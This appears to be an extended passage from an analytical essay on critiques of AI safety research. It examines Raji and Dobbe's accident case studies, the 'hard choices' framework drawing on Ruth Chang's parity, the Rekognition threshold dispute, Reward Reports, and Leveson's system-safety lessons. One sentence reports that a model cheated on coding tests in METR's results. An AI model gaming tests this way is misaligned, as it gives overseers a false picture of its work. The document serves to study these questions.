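The crashes cannot be used to test the agenda's work on exploration, since no improvement to a learning agent's experiments would have affected either of them. The Williston crash is closer to distributional shift, since Tesla blamed the white side of the trailer against a bright sky. The Tempe crash is harder to classify, because the conditions were familiar but the design did not account for them. It may best fit "implementation errors", which the agenda includes in its narrower definition of an accident but which none of its five research problems addresses.

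### Side effects that begin before the model runs

Raji and Dobbe's example of side effects is *Doe v. Netflix*, a class action over the exposure of customers' private viewing. Netflix had released customers' records for the Netflix Prize, a contest in which outside teams competed to improve its recommendations. Researchers then showed how to break the anonymity of the data, and customers sued. Netflix cancelled the contest after the suit.

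Raji and Dobbe take the Netflix case to show that the people who control a system can set its priorities against the interests of people with less power, sometimes knowingly. The company gained better recommendations while its customers bore the risk. They also suggest that Netflix gave way because American law protects video records unusually well. Where the law is weaker, as with young people who cannot stop watching, they see no meaningful change in companies' decisions. That explanation is plausible, but they compare only two issues, which differ in more than their legal protection.

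The 2016 agenda partly anticipated this view. Amodei and colleagues called avoiding side effects a proxy for the real goal of avoiding negative externalities, or costs that fall on other people. They wrote that nobody needs to prevent a side effect that everyone likes. One of their remedies was a system that understands the interests of all the people around it and does not harm them, though a better model of people's preferences would not oblige a company to act on them. Raji and Dobbe call their view complementary, and add that the people affected differ in power and that someone has to decide whose interests the system will take into account.

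They then extend the category to harm that occurs during a model's development. Companies collect millions of faces to train face-recognition systems. Annotators with little pay and training label large amounts of data, some of it disturbing, and the computing uses energy and damages the climate. A penalty on an agent's impact could prevent none of this, because the harm occurs before the agent exists.

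These examples are practices rather than incidents, and Raji and Dobbe describe each in a few sentences. They also write that deep learning for face recognition requires widespread privacy violations "by design". This goes too far, because the technique needs many faces, but whether this violates privacy depends on how a company obtains them.

It is also doubtful that the examples are accidents. For Amodei and his co-authors, an accident had to be a result that the designer did not expect, and a company that hires low-paid annotators knows what it is paying them. Leveson's much broader definition of an accident does not cover the case either, because it requires an unplanned event. The case fits better under her definition of safety, which depends on what stakeholders find unacceptable, provided that the annotators count as stakeholders. The Netflix case is similarly weak evidence against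 the agenda, because Amodei and his co-authors had named privacy as a separate subject that they supported but would not discuss. The examples show how much harm the agenda leaves out, but not that it misdescribes the side effects it covers.

### Watson at M. D. Anderson

For scalable oversight, where the real objective is impractical to check often, Raji and Dobbe discuss the Oncology Expert Advisor, a tool based on IBM's Watson that was meant to recommend cancer treatments. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million on it over five years. They explain that health-privacy law kept patients' records out of reach, so the tool drew on official guidelines and journal articles instead of the experience of real patients, and its advice was often too general to help a doctor. The centre ended the project before any physician had enough confidence to use the tool on a patient.

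Their second example concerns a new drug that works on tumours with a particular genetic mutation, wherever in the body they occur. The US regulator approved it in 2018 based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Experts revised their lung-cancer guidelines to recommend testing for the mutation. Four cases would not change Watson's recommendations, because it relied on statistical patterns in large amounts of data.

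The two examples do not fit together as Raji and Dobbe present them. They write that the programme shut down "as a result", but their source for the shutdown is a 2017 article about the centre's break with IBM, so a drug discovery that they date to 2018 cannot have caused it. They also do not explain why a tool that worked from official guidelines failed to pick up the revised ones. Their evidence that the tool fell short of medicine's "gold standard" is a University of Texas review of the project's procurement, which is at best indirect evidence about the quality of the tool's medical advice.

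The case only partly fits scalable oversight. Doctors could in principle judge the tool's advice, but their time is expensive, and the agenda proposes cheaper substitutes for this kind of judgement. However, the obstacle Raji and Dobbe describe is a law that put the best data out of reach, and using rare feedback more efficiently would not remove that barrier. The agenda covers poor training data under another heading. The new drug is a clear case of distributional shift, since medical practice changed after the system had learned from it.

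The most useful part of their discussion is a comparison with IBM's use of Watson in genomics, where the data are structured and recorded consistently and the task is to find patterns in large amounts of data. Raji and Dobbe call this the most successful Watson product until then. They infer that machine learning suits some uses and makes others unsafe, so the first safety decision is whether to use it at all. Amodei and his co-authors, who were looking for better methods, did not list that decision among their five problems. No patient at M. D. Anderson seems to have been harmed, so the case is at most a near miss in their terms, but it is an accident in Leveson's because she counts a failed mission as a loss.

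### What a handful of cases can support

Raji and Dobbe end with three themes for discussion:

- **Engineering practice:** accidents also come from mistakes in specifying, building, validating, integrating and maintaining a system, and not only from flaws in its theoretical design.
- **Induction:** researchers should check their list of safety problems against case studies, and keep checking it as new cases appear.
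- **Stakeholders:** the designer's intention is too narrow a standard, so the people whom a system affects need a say in its safety requirements and a real way to object.

The Tempe investigation supports the first theme better than Raji and Dobbe's summary of the investigation does. A rule that discarded an object's history, two radars on the same frequency and a one-second delay in braking are errors of specification and integration. Raji and Dobbe mention none of these errors because they are arguing that the technical failure was not the main point. The third theme rests mostly on the Netflix and annotation examples. The crashes add little to it because nobody disputes that a pedestrian's death is a loss.

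They do not say why they chose these three problems and left out reward hacking and distributional shift, although distributional shift describes the Williston crash and the cancer drug better than the headings they used. Reward hacking might have covered the compulsive viewing that they mention under side effects, because a service that maximises viewing time can meet its target by keeping people watching against their own wishes. A purely technical account also looks strongest for reward hacking. In METR's results, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on coding tests with no inattentive driver or hurried manager involved. Examining three problems cannot establish that the whole list of five fails, though examining all five might have led to the same conclusion.

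Raji and Dobbe's boldest claim is that the reported causes in these cases are "hardly ever" a technological malfunction and instead involve poor interactions with users and other stakeholders. Only the two crashes have an official finding of cause. Even if investigators attributed half of all AI accidents to technical malfunction, two accidents chosen at random would both have some other official cause one time in four. At the usual 95% confidence level, two such cases rule out only a malfunction share above about 78%. Raji and Dobbe also picked their cases to illustrate an argument, rather than at random.

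The two findings are also unsurprising for road accidents. Crashes killed 36,560 people on US roads in 2018, and the NTSB told the Senate that the large majority of such fatal crashes can be directly linked to human error. Investigators would probably have named a driver in most of these cases whether or not the car contained AI. System-safety engineers distrust such findings because investigators tend to stop at the person nearest to the accident. It would therefore be inconsistent to count these findings as evidence of what causes accidents.

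Press coverage is no better guide. Raji and Dobbe wrote that journalists focused on the engineering failures in both crashes, while Dobbe wrote two years later that most of the coverage of Tempe focused on the operator. Neither text includes a count of articles. Fortune (2019) covered the software, the operator's phone and Uber's staffing in a single article.

The word "malfunction" is also a problem. Uber's driving system reported no sensor or system failure on the night of the crash, and the delay in braking worked as designed. In that sense nothing malfunctioned. But the robot that breaks the vase doesn't malfunction either, because it does what its objective rewards. Amodei and his co-authors were writing largely about systems that work as built and still do harm. Raji and Dobbe's view also predicts harm without a malfunction, so the absence of one doesn't favour either view. They differ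 over whether a repair should start with the objective and the training or with the organisation that chose them.

Dobbe credits the 2020 paper with an analysis of predictive policing software, which forecasts where crime is likely. In that analysis, developers adjust the model to remove bias, but officers still make more arrests in neighbourhoods that they already patrol heavily, and the records of those arrests go into the next model. The public text contains no such case, so either the workshop version differed or Dobbe misremembered it. The case would have been a better example than most of those in the public text. The software only advises the police, so it belongs to the class of systems that the 2016 agenda treated as having limited potential to cause harm, and the bias returns through the officers' behaviour even after developers adjust the model.

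Much of this criticism is weaker if the paper is judged by what it claims to be. Raji and Dobbe call it "an initial investigation" and offer its themes to inspire future work. Its central claim is also modest enough for a few examples to support. One good counterexample is enough to show that a list of problems is incomplete, and Uber's unwatched recordings are one, because no entry on the 2016 list would prompt anyone to ask who reviews the video. Establishing how often accidents have technical causes would take much more evidence. Someone would have to collect incidents without regard to their causes and sort them by rules fixed in advance. Raji and Dobbe's second theme calls for roughly this kind of work.

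## The hard choices argument: safety criteria as value decisions

Raji and Dobbe want the people whom a system affects to have a say in its safety requirements. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe and colleagues argue that setting these requirements involves value decisions as well as technical ones. Every AI system needs an agreed definition of what would make it safe, and some of the decisions behind that definition trade off values that share no common scale. More data cannot settle such a decision, so a developer who treats it as a measurement makes a value choice on other people's behalf. Dobbe and colleagues conclude that developers should bring these decisions into the open and give the people affected a way to object at each stage.

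Dobbe and colleagues first made this argument in a short 2019 paper, which does not cite Leveson and mentions system safety only in passing. The 2021 version draws on her work and on cybernetics, the study of how systems respond to feedback. It also adds a new first stage of development and renames the central difficulty. Its conclusion is slightly more modest. Dobbe and colleagues had described deliberation in 2019 as the goal of AI safety and "not the procedure by which it is ensured", but in 2021 they wrote "not just the procedure".

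### The Rekognition dispute

The 2019 paper bases its argument on Rekognition, an Amazon service that searches a collection of photographs for a given face. In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used it to search 25,000 public arrest photos for every member of Congress, in a test that cost $12.33. The software matched 28 members with somebody else's arrest photo, according to Snow (2018), in *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*. Nearly 40% of the false matches were of people of colour, who made up 20% of Congress.

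That disparity is unlikely to be due to chance. Of the 28 members of Congress the software mismatched, 11 (nearly 40%) were people of colour. If the software were equally likely to mismatch any member, about six would be people of colour, and 11 or more would occur only about 1.5% of the time. The test is too small to show how large the disparity is, and members of Congress are not a sample of the people police search for.

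Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the wrong setting. Rekognition gives each possible match a confidence score and reports those above a threshold the customer chooses. *About-Face*, by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), explains that a higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones. Each system has its own scale for these scores, so a threshold of 99% does not mean one error in a hundred. The ACLU's search compared about 13 million pairs of faces, enough for even a very rare error to produce false matches.

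The ACLU had left the threshold at its default of 80%. In Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018), an Amazon spokesperson said that 80% was acceptable for photos of hot dogs and chairs, but that the company guided police to use at least 95%. A day later, an Amazon manager recommended 99% to police in a blog post, excerpted in *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (Wood, 2018). In its reply, the ACLU (2018) added an earlier figure from a post that Amazon had written with an Oregon sheriff's office.

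| Date | Threshold | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | 85% | Amazon and the Washington County sheriff's office, on searching arrest photos |
| July 2018 | 80% | Rekognition's default, which the ACLU used |
| 26 July 2018 | at least 95% | Amazon's spokesperson, on police use |
| 27 July 2018 | 99% | Wood, on police use |

Amazon also repeated the search at the 99% setting on a collection about 30 times larger and reported no false matches. Amazon was testing its own product, and a count of false matches does not measure how many true matches the higher setting would miss.

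Dobbe and colleagues get parts of this story wrong. They write that the ACLU used the arrest photos to "train" Rekognition, but the ACLU only searched them. They also say the system "was not explicitly meant to perform" the task it was tested on, although Amazon had helped publish instructions for searching arrest photos. And they present the ACLU as objecting to police use only below a certain accuracy, while Snow called for a moratorium on all police use.

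The threshold still illustrates their main point. Engineers can measure how many false and missed matches each setting produces, but deciding how many innocent people the police may stop to find one more missing child is a value judgment. Much of this dispute did not depend on that judgment, however, because both sides agreed that 80% was too low for police work. Amazon had kept it as the default and left the decision to its customers. According to POGO, Amazon had also helped the Washington County department build a system that returned the best matches however low their scores. Leveson would describe this as a failure to enforce a known safety constraint.

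### Parity

For hard decisions, the argument borrows from the Oxford philosopher Ruth Chang. *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang 2002) begins with comparisons such as one between a Sunday afternoon at a museum and one spent hiking in the woods. Somebody may know all about both outings and find neither better, but this does not necessarily mean that they are equally good.

A small improvement can test that conclusion. Suppose the museum adds a free coffee, which makes the visit slightly better than it was. If the museum and the hike had been exactly equal, the coffee would now make the museum the better outing:

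if V(museum) = V(hike) and V(museum with coffee) > V(museum), then V(museum with coffee) > V(hike),

where V is the value of each outing to this person. But a free coffee seldom settles such a choice. If the museum with coffee is still no better than the hike, the two outings were never equal. *Parity of Value* (2007), a philosophy blog post, sets out the same steps for Mozart and Michelangelo, with a slightly more creative Mozart in place of the coffee.

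Most philosophers assume that two things are comparable only if one is better or they are equally good. On that assumption, the museum and the hike would be incomparable. Chang argues that a fourth relation, parity, can hold between them, in which two options are comparable although neither is better and they are not equally good.

To show that such options are comparable, she starts with an artist so bad that he is clearly worse than Mozart. If he improves in tiny steps, one respect at a time, he eventually matches Michelangelo. She argues that no single step could turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Michelangelo must also be comparable with Mozart. Finally, she argues that the hard cases do not result merely from vague words.

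Chang's argument from tiny steps is the most disputed part. It resembles the puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, although removing enough grains does. Chang argued that the resemblance was superficial. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, replied that her argument does depend on vagueness, and *Parity and Comparability* objects that the argument assumes what it has to prove.

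The critics of AI safety do not need to settle this dispute. Their argument requires only that some options have no ranking that measurement could find, and philosophers who call those options incomparable agree. In 2019 Dobbe and colleagues offered parity as a lens, not as a superior philosophical position. However, one of their examples of a hard choice, a dieter choosing between a banana and a doughnut, is a poor one. Chang holds that options are always compared in some particular respect, and if the goal is to lose weight, the banana is better and the choice is easy.

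Chang argues that a person facing a hard choice can commit herself to one of the options, and that the commitment gives her a new reason to choose it. Someone who resolves to be an outdoors person, for example, gains a reason to go hiking that nobody could have found by studying her earlier preferences. Dobbe and his co-authors apply this idea to AI development, where a commitment is a developer's pledge to the people affected about how a system will operate.

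### Three ways of handling a vague standard

Chang contrasts her view with three others, which differ on whether it is true, in a hard case, that one option is better or the two are equal. Dobbe and colleagues connect each of these views to a practice in AI.

| View | "One is better, or they are equal" | Related position | Favoured feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | true, even if nobody knows which | there is always a correct ranking to act on | learning people's preferences |
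| Incomparabilism | false, and no comparison exists | values are plural and no scheme covers them all | refusing the system |
| Semantic indeterminism | neither true nor false, because the words are vague | communities draw their own boundaries | equitable outcomes, using measures of bias |

"Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence" links epistemicism to Russell's preference-learning machines. If a ranking of the options exists and people are merely ignorant of it, more observation should reveal it. The paper objects that some behaviour is too sparse to learn from, and that observing the rest may require surveillance or invite manipulation. This practical objection is stronger than the philosophical one because it holds even if epistemicism is true.

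"Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence" argues that incomparabilism leads to refusal, as when the scholar Luke Stark likened facial recognition to plutonium. The paper is sympathetic to this position but leaves open whether refusal alone can produce a more just society.

The third practice belongs to their own community. FAccT researchers, they write, have gathered "a multitude of definitions and tools" for finding bias in how systems treat different groups. Companies use these tools to win trust, but the formulas don't specify what fairness should mean in a given setting, so designers end up deciding it. They added this self-criticism in the 2021 version. In 2019 they had attributed semantic indeterminism to software engineers and technology enthusiasts.

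The philosophy is only loosely connected to the practices. Both versions quote Mark Zuckerberg's hunch that a mathematical law governs whom and what people care about, but the quotation illustrates semantic indeterminism in 2019 and epistemicism in 2021. The later use makes more sense, since epistemicism attributes vagueness to ignorance, and people would be ignorant of an undiscovered law. People can also refuse a technology without thinking it incomparable with the alternative. The ACLU, for example, plainly ranked a moratorium above continued police use. Similarly, an engineer may use preference learning because it works well enough, without holding any theory of vagueness.

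Dobbe and his co-authors also differ from Chang in treating hard choices as a product of vagueness. The final stage of her argument is meant to show that cases of parity are not vague. Their argument does not depend on the label, but Chang's theory is narrower than the one they apply.

### Ignorance of a standard and the lack of one

The case against value alignment depends on a distinction between normative uncertainty and normative indeterminacy, which the 2019 paper did not draw. That paper used "normative uncertainty," a term in its subtitle, for the whole problem it addressed. In 2021 Dobbe and colleagues restricted the term to features of the environment that an agent does not yet know and must learn in order to behave well. They introduced "normative indeterminacy" for situations in which there is no agreed standard to learn.

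A self-driving car that crosses a border may be uncertain about the local speed limit, but the limit exists, so the car can look it up or infer it from the traffic. By contrast, when a company first sends delivery robots along a pavement, the town may never have decided whether robots belong there or who should give way. A robot that learns from pedestrians' behaviour could infer that they are happy to step aside, when they are only avoiding a collision that its own presence would cause.

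Dobbe and his co-authors argue that value alignment treats the second kind of case as if it were the first. It assumes that people's preferences have a precise structure that a machine can discover. This criticism is fair to the basic model but less fair to the field. Russell admits that the case of several people is unsolved, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield look to outside institutions. The 2019 paper cites Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield with approval in its introduction, but classes their proposal as epistemicist in its appendix.

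Real disputes usually involve both questions of fact and decisions about values. Testing could establish how often Rekognition mismatches darker faces under police conditions, but nobody has decided what error rate would require a police force to stop using it. A developer who mistakes the factual question for a value decision may hold a public consultation when a test would do. The opposite mistake is more convenient for a company, because running another test postpones a decision that somebody might oppose.

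If no standard exists, people have to make one and keep checking whether it works. Dobbe and colleagues draw on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, whose 2006 article on democracy treats dissent as feedback. In her account, objections to a law are evidence that it has failed in some way its makers did not see. They also keep the majority's decision open to revision, like an experiment that might fail.

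The 2021 paper describes dissent as feedback "outside the distribution of previous inputs" that challenges the agreement behind a system. This wording is useful because a learning system tends to discount rare and extreme inputs as noise, and an objection from a small group looks much like noise. The ACLU's test was dissent in this sense because it came from outside Amazon's customer base and challenged the setting under which the product counted as working.

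### Four decisions in building a system

The 2021 framework divides development into four activities, each with its own dilemma. Developers cycle through them because a later activity can reopen an earlier decision. The 2019 paper had only three stages (design, training and deployment) and applied them to Rekognition. The 2021 paper omits Rekognition, but the case still shows what the fourth activity adds.

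The added stage, specification, comes first. In it, the people involved decide what a system is for, whom it serves and who will answer for it. The dilemma is between inclusion and resolution. If developers consult too few people, the result lacks legitimacy, but if they consult everyone, they may never agree on a list of requirements. In February 2017, according to the ACLU, the Washington County sheriff's office warned Amazon that the ACLU might see their project as "the government getting in bed with big data". Snow reports that the office began using the software without any public debate, even though it knew the ACLU might object. The decision the ACLU most wanted to contest was already in force when it ran its test.

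Featurization is the choice of what a system can represent. An underfeaturized system leaves out something that people may want to take into account, while a misfeaturized one represents something it should not, or represents it badly. In face recognition, avoiding one of these problems can lead to the other. Developers need skin colour labels to measure whether errors fall more heavily on one group, but a system could learn from those labels to sort people by colour.

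In 2019, Dobbe and colleagues used terms from reinforcement learning to describe this dilemma as a choice between model-based and model-free learning. A model-based system plans with a representation of its surroundings, while a model-free one learns directly which actions earn reward. Rekognition is neither, so they recast the dilemma as a choice between building limits on use into the software and letting it extract whatever signals made it most accurate. The 2021 terms are clumsy, but they apply to more kinds of system.

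Optimization sets the system's parameters and the criteria for judging it, and its dilemma is between verification and validation. Both papers reverse the standard engineering meanings of these terms. Engineers normally use verification to mean checking that they built the system right, according to its specification, and validation to mean checking that they built the right system, one that meets its users' needs. The 2019 paper pairs verification with the question "Was the right system built?" and validation with "Was the system built right?" The 2021 version repeats these questions in brackets but puts them after others that mostly follow the normal usage, so its definitions contradict themselves.

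Their discussion of Rekognition follows the standard meaning. Amazon verified its software internally, and the ACLU exposed a weakness in its validation. Understood this way, the dilemma is largely about how a team divides its limited testing time between checking the software against its specification and watching it in use. That is a serious problem for a manager, but it isn't obviously a hard choice in Chang's sense, because one more week of field testing may simply be better. The choice of threshold is a stronger example of what they mean.

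The last activity, integration, covers how the system operates among the people it affects. They need what the economist Albert Hirschman called exit, the ability to leave, or voice, the ability to complain and be heard. The 2019 paper asks whether "users" have these powers, which is the wrong question for Rekognition, since its users are the police. Somebody whose arrest photo is in a sheriff's collection has no contract to cancel. The 2021 version asks about "stakeholders" instead, which includes such people.

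People who had no exit were left with voice, which they exercised mostly outside any channel that Amazon provided. The ACLU records that, by the time of the test, critics had delivered a petition with over 150,000 signatures and a letter from nearly 70 organisations, and that 19 groups of investors and some of Amazon's own employees had written to its chief executive. Amazon kept selling to police for almost two more years. In June 2020 it announced a one-year halt, which the ACLU (2020) credited partly to its own campaign. Amazon later extended the halt indefinitely, and the ACLU's statement on that decision notes that the halt had come amid nationwide protests against police violence (ACLU, 2021). The case supports the view that dissent can carry information that a developer lacks, but it also suggests that a developer may ignore that information until outside pressure harms its business.

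For each activity, the framework also names a quality of judgement that developers should cultivate: solidarity, discernment of context, stewardship and public accountability. It gives no test for these qualities, so an auditor can check whether a company set a threshold of 99% but not whether it showed stewardship in doing so.

### One will and many stakeholders

Chang's theory describes a single person, who resolves a hard choice by putting their will behind one option. Dobbe and colleagues acknowledge this and say they reinterpret her ideas for many stakeholders with different interests and power, but the reinterpretation changes her theory more than they acknowledge.

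In the Rekognition dispute, for example, neither side seems to have found the decision hard in Chang's sense, because each ranked one option above the other. The ACLU thought a moratorium was better than police use, and Amazon thought police use at a high threshold was better than a moratorium. Conflict between people and parity in one person's mind can each exist without the other.

Commitment also works differently in a group. Someone who commits herself to hiking instead of visiting the museum bears the loss herself. When a police force commits itself to a low threshold, the loss falls on anyone the software mistakes for a suspect, who had no part in the commitment. Chang's theory explains why an individual's free choice between options on a par can be reasonable, but not why one party's choice should bind another. Explaining that requires a theory of legitimate authority. Anderson's account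 of dissent supplies only part of one, because it shows why decision-makers should listen to objections but not how much weight to give each one.

The argument does not need the extension. Its practical conclusion, that developers should not present value choices as measurements, follows from disagreement at least as easily as from parity. Parity helps answer those who expect the disagreement to disappear once everyone has the facts. If even one well-informed person can find that two designs cannot be ranked, a group has no reason to expect a ranking.

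### Could a machine represent a hard choice?

Dobbe and his co-authors deny that mathematical formalism alone can resolve such problems. A defender of value alignment could answer that a machine can at least represent these problems. For example, a system might assign a probability of one half to each of two descriptions of its owner's preferences.

| Outing | First description | Second description | Average |
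|---|---|---|---|
| Museum | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Museum with coffee | 10.5 | 6.5 | 8.5 |
| Hike | 6 | 10 | 8 |

A system that maximises the average treats the museum and the hike as equal, so adding coffee to the museum makes it the better choice. The small-improvement argument rules this out. If the system instead ranked two outings only when both descriptions agreed, it would rank the museum with coffee above the museum without it, and would rank neither against the hike. This reproduces the whole pattern with ordinary numbers, so the first system failed because it averaged the descriptions, not because it used several.

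Chang would not accept this as a full account of parity, because the rule identifies pairs with no ranking but does not distinguish parity from incomparability. A simpler method gives each outing a range of values and treats outings with overlapping ranges as on a par. In *Parity, interval value, and choice*, Chang argues that parity is incompatible with any representation of value by intervals. The table shows one difficulty with the overlap rule. The museum ranges from 6 to 10 without coffee and from 6.5 to 10.5 with it, so the rule would put the two visits on a par, although the visit with coffee is plainly better.

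The practical question for an engineer is what the system does when it finds no ranking, and Chang has become more supportive of technical work on this than the 2021 paper might suggest. In the New Statesman (2021), she called Russell's proposal ingenious but rejected the idea that alignment is a problem of uncertainty about values. She has since proposed her own design, which Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes as a replacement for the assumption that one option must always be better than, worse than or equal to another. It gives the example of two job candidates with different qualifications. In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), she said that AI should learn to recognise hard choices and present them to people. She called this fix necessary for alignment, and warned that a forced ranking distorts values and becomes misalignment when systems act on it at scale.

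Chang's proposal resembles Russell's robot with its off switch, but Russell's robot treats its owner's decision as evidence of preferences she already had. If Chang is right, an owner facing a hard choice has no answer until she commits to one. A machine that recorded her decision as a discovered preference and applied it to the next person would turn one person's commitment into a general rule.

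None of this resolves disagreement within a group. If the two descriptions in the table belong to two people instead of one, the cautious rule ranks options only when both agree. Each person then has a veto, and the system returns every decision on which they differ to them.

### When deliberation should end

A veto favours the status quo, and the 2021 framework has a similar difficulty. Dobbe and colleagues say that developers must settle in advance any open questions that would prevent the system from operating successfully, and leave the others for stakeholders to judge. But people who disagree about a system usually disagree about what would count as success. A police force may consider Rekognition successful if it produces leads, while a civil-liberties group may judge it by how many people are stopped by mistake.

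If no agreement emerges, the framework allows for not building the system. Including this option is valuable because design processes seldom consider it, but it is not neutral. Wood mentions lost children and victims of trafficking whom face recognition might help to find, and a decision not to build it could harm them. The framework provides no way to weigh that loss against other harms, and it sets no deadline, voting rule or final authority. Dobbe and his co-authors partly accept these limits. They quote the observation that social problems are never solved, only "re-solved—over and over again", and describe their framework as conceptual.

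This openness separates the framework from the engineering discipline it invokes. At Bhopal the constraint was a temperature limit, so anyone with a thermometer could check whether the plant had exceeded it. A safety engineer needs deliberation to end, at least for a while, in a constraint definite enough to enforce. The better reading of the framework is that each decision should be definite but provisional, with a known way to reopen it.

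In 2022 and 2023, Gilbert and other co-authors tried to put that idea into practice with Reward Reports, documents that accompany a learning system throughout its life. The proposal starts from reinforcement learning, in which a system's behaviour may change after release as it responds to its users. Existing documentation mostly describes a model or dataset at one moment. A Reward Report records what the system is optimising and why the designers chose that objective, which failures they know of, who has an interest in the system, and how those people can seek redress. It also states what will trigger a review and logs changes.

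Several parts of the framework reappear there in a form that can be checked. The reasons for the objective correspond to specification, and the means of redress correspond to voice. The review triggers come closest to answering when to deliberate, since they let a developer settle a question now and say what evidence would reopen it. For Rekognition, a similar document would have had to give one threshold for police use and the reasons for it. It would then have been harder to explain four different figures in 14 months.

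Gilbert and his co-authors wrote sample reports for Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, a film recommender, a game-playing program and a traffic-control project. The samples show that the format can accommodate very different systems, but not that a company would fill it in candidly or change an objective in response to outside feedback. A Reward Report gives critics a recorded decision to dispute, but the developer still writes the report, chooses the triggers and decides how to respond when one is met.

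## Safety as a property of the whole system: Leveson's lessons applied to AI

The hard choices framework does not explain how a decision about values becomes a constraint that somebody enforces, so Dobbe looked for the answer in engineering. In his 2022 chapter, he draws an implication for AI from each of the seven lessons in Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* and adds a tool for each. He calls the tools a starting point and warns that they are hard to apply because AI systems are flexible.

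| Leveson's lesson | Implication for AI | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1. High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety | Look for hazards in the whole system | Hazard analysis that informs both design and oversight |
| 2. Chains of events cannot adequately explain accidents | Set limits on people and institutions as well as software | Accident models based on constraints |
| 3. Probability may not be the best language for risk | State the conditions for safe control | The process model |
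| 4. Operator error is a product of the operator's environment | Keep designers, operators and affected people working from a similar picture of the system | Designs with redundancy, gradual control and tolerance of error |
| 5. Reliable software is not necessarily safe | Analyse the software together with the organisations it depends on | System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) |
| 6. Systems drift towards higher risk | Keep checking after release | Audits, investigations and reporting systems |
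| 7. Blame is the enemy of safety | Build an organisation that can learn | Just culture |

Of Leveson's lessons, those on reliability, chains of events and probability conflict most with agent-centred AI safety, in which researchers look for the problem in the AI agent itself.

### Reliable parts and missing constraints

Dobbe uses Leveson's lesson about reliability to criticize the 2016 agenda. He objects that it concentrates on the AI component (its objective, data and parameters) and so does not cover how people use that component. This is a fair criticism of the agenda's scope, but "reliability" misdescribes its goal, because the agenda's example robot breaks a vase while cleaning exactly as its objective rewards.

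Dobbe's remedy is to widen the system boundary to include the conditions that contribute to accidents and that the designers can at least partly control. Designers can then turn each hazard into a requirement. Somebody else has to take responsibility for conditions beyond their control, so the analysis must cover institutions too. The rule is practical, but where it puts the boundary depends on who the designer is. A city that commissions a fraud-detection model and employs the staff who use it controls far more than a company that sells the same model to fifty cities.

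Leveson also argues that a system can be safe without being reliable. This may be the more important half of her lesson for AI, because learned models always make some errors. For example, a model that often picks the wrong families for a benefits check does little harm if the check is a phone call offering help with the form, but even a few errors are serious if the check stops a family's payments for months.

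The lesson about chains of events concerns how people explain accidents. When investigators trace a chain of events back from a crash, the cause they find depends on where they stop. In a constraint-based explanation, they instead identify which limit should have held and who should have enforced it. From the Williston crash, for example, Dobbe derives a limit on how long a driver can disengage and another on where Tesla's vision system may operate. Both limits give somebody a specific change to make, whichever event came first.

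Constraints also differ from the penalties that agent-centred research adds to an objective, because a large enough reward can outweigh a penalty. Suppose a machine can choose plan A, with a reward of 100 and 3 units of harm, or plan B, with a reward of 50 and no harm. With a penalty of 10 per unit of harm, A scores 70 and B scores 50, so the machine chooses A. A penalty above about 17 would make it choose B, but it would choose A again if A's reward were high enough. A constraint that allows at most one unit of harm rules out A whatever its reward.

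Some learning algorithms accept constraints, but these usually limit average harm. A plan with a 1% chance of causing 100 units of harm would therefore satisfy a limit of one unit. Dobbe acknowledges this research but judged in 2022 that it had produced no workable method at scale. He therefore considers it dangerous to rely on the model alone and wants safeguards outside it as well, such as a fail-safe device or an office procedure.

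### Is probability the wrong language for risk?

Leveson writes that risk and safety "may be best understood and communicated in ways other than probabilistic risk ...". Dobbe goes further, arguing that training a model reduces the probability of a bad output but never guarantees that the system stays out of danger. He adds that a reward function, like a probabilistic risk assessment, combines many dangerous scenarios into one function without spelling them out.

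That comparison is unfair to risk assessment, because risk analysts spell out the scenarios and a training objective contains no such list. Nuclear regulators have used risk assessment since the 1970s. Analysts describe a sequence of failures, such as a pipe breaking, a pump failing to start and the backup pump failing too, then estimate a probability for each step and combine the probabilities.

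The method's weakness is that it counts only the failures the analyst has thought of. If each of two pumps fails once in 100 attempts, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 attempts. If a flood also disables both pumps once in 1,000 attempts, the true figure is about 11 in 10,000. An analyst who overlooks the flood gets a precise figure that is too low by a factor of eleven. The engineers of the Ariane 5 made a similar mistake with their backup computer.

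However, nuclear analysts do include the shared causes of failure they can identify. They can also calculate which repair would reduce the risk most, which a list of constraints cannot show. Other industries use such methods too. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) says that the processes of functional safety assessment are well defined in existing standards. One of those standards, IEC 61508, sets limits on how often a safety function may fail.

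The lesson therefore holds as a warning against relying on a probability instead of searching for hazards, but it is overstated if it means that engineers should avoid probabilities. Constraints need numbers too, because somebody has to count how often they are broken. The warning is stronger for AI than for a reactor, because reactor designs change slowly and their parts have long failure records, whereas retraining can make a model's measured error rate out of date.

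### The process model

Dobbe's alternative starts with a controller, which may be a program, a person or a combination of the two. The controller can keep a process safe only if it meets four conditions, which together form the process model:

- **Goal:** it has objectives and safety constraints to enforce.
- **Action:** it can change the state of the process.
- **Observability:** it can find out what that state is.
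- **Model:** it contains a picture of how the process behaves. A human controller also needs a picture of how the AI behaves.

A home thermostat meets these conditions with a set temperature, a switch for the boiler, a thermometer and the assumption that the boiler warms the room. If somebody leaves a window open, that assumption fails, and the boiler may run all night even though every part works.

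Leveson argues that accidents often happen because the controller has an inaccurate picture of the process it controls. The controller may then make four kinds of error: taking an unsafe action, omitting a necessary one, acting at the wrong time, or stopping an action too soon or too late.

### Two Dutch systems that are easy to confuse

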